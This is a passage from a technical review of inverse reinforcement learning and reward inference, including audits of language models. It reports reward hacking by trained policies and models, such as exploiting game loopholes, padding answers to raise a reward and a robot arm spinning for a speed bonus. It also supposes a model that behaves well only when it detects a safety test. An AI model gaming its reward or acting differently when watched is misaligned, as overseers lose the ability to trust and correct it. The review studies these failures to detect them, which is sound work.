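| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The results are the best of three training runs. A high score doesn't always mean that the learned reward was right. On Q*bert, T-REX's reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. D-REX's policy used a known loophole in the same game that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, T-REX's reward favoured long, close games.

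T-REX tolerates some random mistakes in the ranking. On the simulated Hopper, it still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. For the Atari games, online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, and the most common answer was right for between 63% and 88% of pairs. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because collecting more rankings can reinforce them. If someone ranks the careful user's deliveries only by speed, more rankings will strengthen the evidence that the user is in a hurry.

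### Knowing who did what

When recordings come from several people, the learner may know who made each one but not who is good at the task. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit one shared set of reward weights θ, along with two personal quantities for each demonstrator $i$. One is an error $\epsilon_i$ in the weights, and the other is an inverse temperature $\beta_i$, which is high for someone whose choices are steady. The modelled policy is

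$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

Their method, IRLEED, finds all these quantities by maximum likelihood. The gradient for the shared weights is

$$\sum_i \beta_i\, (\tilde f_i - \bar f_i)$$

where $\tilde f_i$ is the demonstrator's feature averages and $\bar f_i$ is the model's. This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, except that steadier people count for more.

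The courier example shows why pooling all demonstrators is a mistake. If half the recordings come from the careful user and half from someone with the same weights but a temperature of 10, a single fit gives $a$ = 0.04 and $b$ = 0.19, a ratio of 4.2 instead of 2.5. Fitting a separate temperature for each person recovers the right ratio.

IRLEED also includes the personal errors because a steady demonstrator can still be wrong. But these errors make the shared weights ambiguous. If one demonstrator acts as if $b$ were 0.5 and an equally steady but impatient one acts as if it were 0.25, the shared $b$ could be anything, because the personal errors can make up the difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large errors, which here would set the shared $b$ to the midpoint, 0.375. With $a$ = 0.2, the courier would then take E, through the flowers. If everyone is impatient, the shared $b$ will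 be 0.25, and there will be no sign of the error. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED improved on ordinary maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average, especially when the demonstrators were steady but biased. Another test combined a program's Atari demonstrations with human recordings that had different colours and timing. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Q*bert. IQ-Learn, which IRLEED extends, doesn't distinguish the sources and hardly improved. The tests outside the grid world measured only how well the policies performed, so they don't show whether the learned rewards were right.

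In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator as a mixture of one good policy and one bad policy, and define skill as the share of good steps. Their program trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each recorded step. A step that looks like the work of a skilled demonstrator is probably good, so the program labels the steps on that basis, re-estimates each demonstrator's skill from the labels, and repeats. The probability that a step is good then provides the reward for training a new policy.

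This procedure does not identify which of the two policies is the good one, so the program can mistake each for the other. The same sign ambiguity appears in the impossibility proof, and a little outside evidence resolves it. In Pan and colleagues' tests, asking an expert about one step worked about as well as asking about five.

The method also needs demonstrators to differ in skill. With six demonstrators whose share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90%, more than 99.8% of the steps that the program labelled good were good. When all six were between 5% and 15%, this figure fell to between 43% and 79%, depending on the task. Further training alongside the new policy raised it to at least 88%. On the simulated Ant, the policy's return in this harder test was 5,932, compared with 1,473 for the best alternative trained on the same mixed data. But the researchers created the data by mixing two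 policies, exactly as the method assumes, and set the program to label the right overall share of steps as good.

### Having behaviour with known rewards

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), a method by Schwarzer and colleagues, infers rewards directly from behaviour. It learns from earlier tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses a task's recordings into a list of numbers. A second network uses this list to predict the reward in a given state. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions.

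Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the prediction approaches the average reward under the posterior. Planning with this average gives the highest expected return. If half the courier's past users were careful and half hurried, and a new user takes route A once, the average weights are $a$ = 0.24 and $b$ = 0.45. The courier would take E, which is the right decision given the remaining 14% chance that the user is hurried. However, SRI would give the same output for a user known to have exactly these weights, so the output doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

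The recorded behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the recordings only showed an arm reaching towards the target. Policies trained on SRI's rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Ordinary imitation made no progress. In another test, the recorded arm circled the wrong place. The table shows how much of the distance the new policies closed with different amounts of training data.

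| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 81% | 50% |
| 1,280 | 100 | 86% | 61% |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 93% | 78% |

A person could label enough states by hand for the simpler task, but could hardly label the 12.8 million used for the bottom row. The labelled states also need to cover the places a new policy could reach. When they didn't, SRI sometimes predicted false peaks in the reward, which the policy could exploit.

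All the behaviour in these tests was simulated, and the new recordings came from the same process as the training recordings. A network trained on impatient users, who act on only half their true $b$, would learn to double the $b$ that behaviour implies. For a patient user with weights $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.25, it would infer $b$ = 0.5 and take D, although this user prefers E.

### Knowing only a limit on each person's mistakes

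Sometimes a designer can say only that a demonstrator is never far from the best. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, turn this into a constraint on the reward. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy under reward $r$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the declared limit for demonstrator $k$, then

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k$$

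The method keeps every reward that satisfies the constraint for all the demonstrators. When every limit is zero, these rewards form the feasible reward set for perfect demonstrators. The method makes no assumption about how the mistakes arise.

A limit means nothing until the scale of the reward is fixed, so suppose that $a$ + $b$ = 0.7, as for the careful user. One demonstrator always takes B and is at most 0.4 below the best. Comparing B with A and C gives

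$$1.4 - 5a \le 0.4, \qquad 6a - 2.8 \le 0.4$$

so $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.53. A second demonstrator always takes A and is at most 0.1 below the best. Comparing A with B gives 5$a$ − 1.4 ≤ 0.1, which narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.3. The courier still can't choose between D and E, because D is better when $a$ is below about 0.23 and E is better when it is above.

Kim and colleagues proved two theorems that bound how far the truly best policy can fall short under any reward that satisfies all the constraints.

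The first theorem gives a small limit if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and has a small average $\varepsilon$. In the courier example, the second demonstrator always takes the best route, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.1.

The second doesn't need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, as long as each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator. For that to happen, the wrong reward must make the gap between the best policy and that demonstrator wider than it is under some correct reward. The demonstrator's declared limit on that gap must also be nearly exact, so that the wider gap exceeds it.

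Neither theorem guarantees that the reward will transfer. Route A is best for every value of $a$ up to 0.28, so even complete success in the old neighbourhood would only narrow $a$ to between 0.2 and 0.28, and the choice between D and E changes at 0.23. More demonstrators on the old routes can't narrow this range if their limits are correct. But the method also accepts comparisons with a minimum margin. If the user says that A is better than B by at least 0.3, then 1.4 − 5$a$ ≥ 0.3, so $a$ is at most 0.22 and the courier takes D.

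The main experiment used a grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the long way round. Kim and colleagues measured a form of regret, the amount by which the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward. Their method's regret was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, while regret for maximum entropy stayed near 0.55. For any given shortcut, 19 of the 20 demonstrators take the long way round, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour learns a reward that favours the longer route.

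This measure can't detect a useless reward, because a reward that is the same everywhere has zero regret. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing, from those that remain, the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a policy known to be bad. For the courier, with random choice as the bad policy, this rule picks $a$ = 0.2 and therefore D, which is correct, but the decision comes from the rule rather than the constraints.

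A second experiment avoided the problem with the measure. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to evaluate answers to arithmetic questions that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the trained model preferred a fully correct answer to one with a single wrong tool. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the win rate was 0.702 for the new method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, while a constant reward would get 0.5. But the new method's bad policy wrote "unknown" for every tool, so its training directly discouraged the demonstrators' typical mistake. Maximum entropy training included no such signal, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference this explains.

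### When the declared limit is wrong

A limit that is too strict can make the courier certain of the wrong answer. If someone declares a limit of 0.2 for the demonstrator who always takes B, instead of the true 0.4, $a$ must be at least 0.24. With the second demonstrator, the range is then 0.24 to 0.3, which excludes the true weights, and every reward in it favours E. A limit of 0.8 would be safer because it gives a range of 0.12 to 0.3, which correctly leaves the choice open.

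Wrong limits sometimes contradict each other, which reveals the error. If a third demonstrator always took C and had a declared limit of 0.4, $a$ would have to be at least 0.4, and no reward would satisfy all three constraints. The mistaken limit of 0.2 can't be detected this way because it is compatible with the other limit.

Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the true ones are unknown, then tightening them while checking performance on validation data. Those data need to include independent evidence of what the user wants, such as a few direct comparisons, because more recordings of the same people would repeat the same mistakes. In both experiments, Kim and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 for every demonstrator. With strict constraints, a single wrong limit can exclude the true reward however many other limits are right, whereas one wrong pair in a long ranking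 changes T-REX's fit only slightly. The version for neural networks penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so a wrong limit distorts the learned reward without ruling out the true one.

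## Applying the methods to language models

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to train and audit language models. In training, they infer a reward from good answers and use it to improve a model. In an audit, they infer a reward from a finished model's outputs to find out what its training taught it to pursue. A reward used for training only has to lead to better answers, but one used for an audit has to describe the model correctly, which is much harder to check.

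A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. A complete answer is a trajectory. The dynamics are trivial, because each action just adds its token to the text. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers, too many for any program to add up the exponentials in the noisily rational formula.

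### What fine-tuning does, and what a reward adds

Language models usually learn from expert answers through supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of those answers more probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this is behavioural cloning. This method penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something an expert wrote, but only lightly for also giving some probability to answers no expert would write.

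A fine-tuned model can produce answers, and an explicit reward makes it possible to compare them. A program can use the reward to choose among several answers, or to train the model on its own answers to prompts that no expert has answered. If the reward has readable features, a person can inspect it.

Training on a reward normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the fine-tuned one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy is then

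$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/T\big)$$

This is the noisily rational model with a reference policy, and the weight of the penalty, $T$, acts as the temperature.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that keeps the reward small enough for people to read. PARED alternates between training a discriminator and a policy, as GAIL does, but its discriminator receives only eight numbers for each answer.

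1. **Collect demonstrations.** GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers to prompts from a public dataset, half for adults and half for children.
2. **Sample the model's own answers** to prompts from the same dataset.
3. **Measure the features.** Another language model rates each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness. The other six features are five topic proportions and the length.
4. **Fit a discriminator** for each audience, which estimates the probability $D$ that an answer is a demonstration. It is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights plus a constant.
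5. **Use $\log D$ as the reward**, either to pick the best of several answers or for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the program keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's recent answers.

Using the discriminator to pick the best answer helped only a little. Given a demonstration and an answer from another model, it assigned the demonstration the higher probability 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers from the same model, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

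Reinforcement learning worked better. The table shows how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred each trained model to the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, here a demonstration and the model's own answer, with the demonstration treated as better.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
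| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then training on the two ratings alone | 73.8% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED helped when added to fine-tuning but was a poor substitute for it. With 500, it did better than fine-tuning even when used alone. Used alone, it also beat fine-tuning by 71.7% to 56.1% in a test with different prompts and 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2.

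However, the reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone, because two of its features are quality ratings from a larger model. The last row of the table suggests that the demonstrations add something to those ratings. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the test on a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, training on the ratings alone reached 75.9%, while PARED reached only 61.8%. The demonstrations and the verdicts also came from language models, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

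### How a model exploits the reward

The readable weights helped explain a failure. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and froze it, the fine-tuned model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The win rate fell to 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone.

The weights on length and its square were positive for both audiences. Ignoring interactions with other features, the extra 900 tokens multiplied the discriminator's odds that an answer was a demonstration by about 8 for children and 11 for adults. By the end, it nearly always gave the model's answers a higher probability of being demonstrations than it gave real demonstrations. Length had presumably helped to distinguish demonstrations from the model's first answers, and the discriminator had no evidence about answers three times as long.

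Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the discriminator was frozen. But someone has to suspect length before removing it, whereas refitting can also correct shortcuts nobody has thought of, if the features capture them.

### Reading the reward from the fine-tuned model

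Other methods need no discriminator because, like GenPQR, they start from the logarithm of the policy itself. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply this to individual tokens. They proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which fits the long-run value of each action instead of its reward. With no discounting, the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token is

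$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, so they don't change which answers are best. The model therefore supplies a reward for every token. In one example, the researchers changed a correct wage calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward was low exactly at the incorrect digit.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model rewarded with them can get a higher total by stopping early. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer has a total reward of −6.9 and a 20-token answer −13.9. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward then measures how much the second half of fine-tuning changed the answer's log-probability. It still depends on length. If the halfway copy gives each token a probability of 0.45, the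 totals become 1.1 and 2.1, so the longer answer gets the higher reward.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one, and give the reward only at the end of an answer:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}$$

The courier example shows why such a reward can improve on fine-tuning and why it is risky. Suppose the pretrained model chooses routes like the hurried user, and the fine-tuned model chooses like the careful user. The log ratios for A, B and C are 1.84, 0.14 and −2.06. Apart from a constant, these are the rewards for $a$ = −0.3 and $b$ = 0.4. This reward favours delay, although both users dislike it, because it describes only the difference between the two users.

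If the courier trains further on this reward, with a penalty of weight 1 for diverging from the fine-tuned policy, it takes route A 89% of the time instead of 55%. The careful user's average reward rises from −2.30 to −2.05. But the courier now acts as if $a$ were −0.1 and $b$ were 0.9, so in the new neighbourhood it would prefer a pointless 30-minute route along the pavement to the 12-minute route D.

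### When these rewards beat plain fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations and then trained them further on the same prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the further-trained models' answers beat the fine-tuned models' answers in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test. Without the halfway copy, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. Rewarding each token separately, instead of giving the total reward at the end, raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points for three of the models and by 11 to 14 points for Mistral 7B.

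The new models may lead just because the extra training makes them choose their most likely tokens more often, much as the courier settles on route A. But they kept their lead when the researchers varied how randomly each model chose tokens, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues used prompts that mostly didn't appear in the fine-tuning data. Mistral 7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4, whereas extending the fine-tuning from two passes through the data to six lowered it to 24.2. Llama 3 8B's accuracy in following instructions rose from 28% to 41%, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions, when it reasoned step by step, fell from 26% to 18%.

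Some of the gains in conversation probably came from longer answers. In a version of the test with more similar prompts, Llama's win rate rose from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers fell slightly, from 19.7% to 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the reward token by token, and report that problems with answer length complicated the training.

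They found that the method works less well with a weak pretrained model, poor demonstrations or too much fine-tuning. A reward taken from the fine-tuned model also can't correct a fault that all the demonstrations share, such as wordiness.

### Extracting a reward from a finished model

In an audit, the demonstrations are the model's own answers. Most language models learn from a reward at some stage, typically in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a network trained on people's preferences. An outside auditor seldom has access to that network, but can instead give the same prompts to the model from before and after this training, treat the trained model's answer in each pair as preferred, and fit a reward to the pairs.

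*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers a known goal. The researchers trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then inferred a reward from pairs of answers. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% and 89% accuracy. The researchers then retrained the 70-million-parameter model from its state before this training, using its inferred reward. The probability of a toxic answer fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

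The test was easier than a real audit because the pairs matched non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic ones from the earlier model, so the selection of data already revealed the goal. The method also depended on successful training. When RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Learning from the difficult pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Failures* that most pairs give the learner very little information, because almost any reasonable reward ranks them correctly. Their failure-aware method concentrates on the remaining pairs.

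1. Fit a reward $R_D$ to all the pairs, using a maximum-margin or maximum-entropy rule.
2. Mark a pair as a failure if the preferred answer's reward is lower than the other's, or only slightly higher. If the auditor has toxicity labels, also mark pairs in which the reward contradicts a label.
3. Train a second function, $R_F$, on the failures with a stricter rule, such as a larger required margin. The inferred reward is $R_D + R_F$.
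4. Repeat, lowering the threshold for a failure and giving the failures less weight as training goes on.

Patel and colleagues tested this on models trained to avoid toxic language, with 20,000 pairs for each model. They then used the inferred rewards to retrain a model with 360 million parameters. Its share of toxic answers fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard reward and 4% with the true reward.

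The table shows how well the rewards from a 410-million-parameter model distinguished preferred outputs from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also shows how far those rewards were from the true reward after removing differences in scale and constant offset, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Maximum margin: separation | Maximum margin: distance | Maximum entropy: separation | Maximum entropy: distance |
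|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with labels | 0.904 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues' table shows that the version without labels separated the outputs better than the standard method, but its rewards were further from the truth. This contradicts their claim that it recovered the reward most faithfully. The result matters for auditing because an auditor who doesn't know the goal has no labels for it.

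They also prove that the stricter rule leaves fewer possible rewards. The smaller set isn't necessarily more accurate, however, because some failures happen by chance. If the earlier model chooses routes like the hurried user and the trained model chooses like the careful user, then in about 8% of the pairs where they differ, the trained model happens to take the route that the careful user likes less. The true reward ranks the trained model's route lower in all of these pairs, so the method would treat them as failures and push the inferred reward away from the true one.

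### Keeping track of the alternatives

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Part of this variation could come from a different constant or scale, and that part would be harmless.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a posterior over rewards instead of choosing one. They update it in five rounds, using one batch of pairs per round, and then train the earlier model on the average reward. Training on the reward from the first round alone produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words because they have almost no content. Rewards from the later rounds led to fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Accuracy on pairs also rose over the five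 rounds, but accuracy doesn't always reflect how uncertain a reward is. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly and one fitted over five rounds ranked 75.2%, although the posterior was much narrower after five rounds.

The posterior can also flag unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, its uncertainty distinguished the resulting outputs from ordinary ones with a separation of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But the uncertainty rises with distance from the training data almost by construction, because the reward is linear in features centred on that data. High uncertainty can therefore show that a text is unusual without showing that the reward is wrong about it.

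### What an extracted reward shows

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out a trained model's answer from a group in which all the others come from the earlier model. The network's best possible output for an answer is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, plus a constant for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity for training.

Such a ratio exists for almost any pair of models, even if the later one only copied text and never received a reward. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model represents the reward or uses it to choose its words. Beigi and colleagues break the reward down into readable features, but these features are in their own reward network, not in the model they are auditing.

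The ratio also leaves out everything the two models have in common. If the earlier model already flattered its users and RLHF didn't change that, the flattery would not show up in the extracted reward. A reward inferred from a change can therefore describe the resulting behaviour poorly, as with the courier's apparent liking for delay.

The case for auditing is strongest when the aim is modest. Beigi and colleagues look for a reward that explains how the model's behaviour changed, and say it need not be the exact training reward. They start with known examples of reward hacking, such as padded answers, and look for features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward on those examples. They report that these features identify hacked outputs with over 90% precision, and that training against them reduces the hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original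 level. Developers could use this method to find the cause of a fault they have already noticed. It also needs only text samples from the model before and after the change, so an auditor can use it without access to the training data or the reward network.

The case against is that these methods may miss faults that nobody has noticed. In all four projects, the researchers knew what reward or fault to look for, so none of the tests required an auditor to discover an unknown goal. The largest model that Bou and colleagues audited also has only 8 billion parameters. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that rewards that fit the same outputs can still diverge in new conditions. For example, if a model avoids insults only when it detects a safety test, and all the auditor's prompts look like safety tests, the extracted reward will penalise insults everywhere.

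The same paper proposes finding all the rewards that fit a model's behaviour and using them to put an upper limit on the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. This would be more informative than a single reward, but the limit would hold only if one of those rewards was the right explanation. Bou and colleagues use a linear reward on features of the answer alone. An answer therefore gets the same reward whatever the prompt, so this kind of reward can't represent a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

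## Testing an inferred goal, and acting while it is uncertain

An inferred reward can predict a person's choices well and still produce very bad behaviour. Over 20 deliveries, the careful user's choices gave weights of $a$ = −0.13 and $b$ = 0.11. These weights rank routes A, B and C correctly. On new deliveries along those routes, they give the user's choices an average log-probability of −0.92, compared with −0.89 for the true weights and −1.10 for guessing. They also lead to the right choice, D, in the new neighbourhood. But they reward extra minutes, so a courier that could take any route would prefer a three-hour route along the pavements. That route scores 23.4 under the inferred weights but −36 under the user's true weights.

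No recorded route lasted longer than 10 minutes, so the recordings contained no evidence about such a tour. Optimisation makes gaps like this dangerous, because a program that looks for the highest reward will tend to find cases where the inferred reward is too high by mistake, and these are often unlike the recorded examples.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a reward that fails one of them needs fixing before anyone runs the rest.

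| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict choices kept out of the fitting | Too little data, or a reward no better than a simple rule | Errors about anything the recordings don't cover |
| 2. Ask people for fresh comparisons, including some of unusual behaviour | Disagreement between the reward and people outside the recordings | Mistakes that people make consistently, and behaviour nobody thought to include |
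| 3. Change a feature that shouldn't matter | Dependence on irrelevant details | A relevant feature used in the wrong way |
| 4. Optimise the reward in new environments and measure regret | Whether the errors lead to bad decisions | Problems in environments nobody tried |
| 5. Inspect the behaviour with the highest reward | Loopholes that nobody predicted | Loopholes the search didn't find |

The courier's faulty weights pass the first test, and they also pass the fourth if the new neighbourhood has only routes D and E. The second test would reveal the fault if someone compared a 10-minute pavement route with a 20-minute one, and the fifth would reveal it if the search included long routes. For the third test, a designer can use the idea behind Masked IRL's penalty by adding noise to an irrelevant feature and checking whether the reward changes.

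Measuring regret requires the true reward, which is available in a simulator but not for a real user, who has to judge the resulting behaviour instead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a good reward can also fail the test if the training program can't optimise it, and a bad one can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. For example, if the user ranks three places A, B, C and the learner infers A, C, B, the learner will behave perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and will then go to C, the user's last choice.

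### Rewards that latch onto the wrong cause

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how far an inferred reward's predictive accuracy can diverge from the behaviour it produces. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons between simulated runs. The runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, and the true reward decided every comparison, so there were no human errors. The inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. The table shows how well each inferred reward predicted new comparisons, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the inferred and true rewards.

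| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with inferred reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the policies can't explain these failures. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward averaged only 124. The same check can also show that the fault lies in the training rather than the reward. On a running task, with the largest dataset, the better policy scored 816 under the inferred reward and the policy trained on that reward scored 191, so the training program had failed to find behaviour that the reward correctly favoured.

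In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good runs had slightly faster arm movements on average, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The policy folded the arm and spun it fast enough for this bonus to outweigh everything else.

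Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's speed, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because there the reward misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Testing for sensitivity to irrelevant inputs would miss this kind of error.

Leaving inputs out of the reward model also caused failures. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received information about what happened to the food, but only 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, so leaving it out made inferring the goal much harder but had far less effect on controlling the robot.

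Higher predictive accuracy didn't always mean better behaviour. When the simulated raters made mistakes, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for straying from the training data, but the policies exploited the penalty and performance got worse. A more promising remedy is to ask people to compare the new policy's behaviour with older runs, then refit the reward. A single comparison between feeding the patient and waving a spoon behind their head would provide information that thousands of ordinary runs lacked.

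### Measuring the distance between rewards

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a designer can compare it with the inferred one without training a policy. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing which decisions are best. Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores such differences and is computed in two steps.

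1. Remove potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. If someone raises the potential of a state, the change in $r(s,a,s')$ and the change in the averages cancel.

2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale and added constants.

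An inferred goal can still lead to a wrong decision when its distance from the true goal is small. Rounding the careful user's scores gave weights of $a$ = 0.5 instead of 0.2 and $b$ = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

| Route | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| B | −2.4 | −5.0 |
| C | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| D | −2.4 | −6.0 |
| E | −2.7 | −5.25 |

Each delivery is a single decision, so there is no shaping to remove. Over routes A, B and C, the correlation between the true and inferred rewards is 0.98 and the distance is 0.09. But the true reward is higher for D than for E, while the inferred reward is higher for E. Including D and E in the coverage lowers the correlation to 0.87 and raises the distance to 0.25. The correlation is still high because it averages over all the routes, while the courier's decision depends only on D and E.

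EPIC does come with a guarantee. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the inferred one, the regret of the best policy for $\hat r$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(r, \hat r)$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes any transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The bound applies even in an environment with new dynamics, provided that the coverage includes the transitions made there. But with γ = 0.9, the multiplier is at least 160 times the size of the reward, so the distance has to be tiny before the bound is informative.

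The distance was more useful in experiments than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in the movable-wall maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. They measured the distances in the original maze, using runs from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the altered maze.

| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture | True return in the altered maze |
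|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
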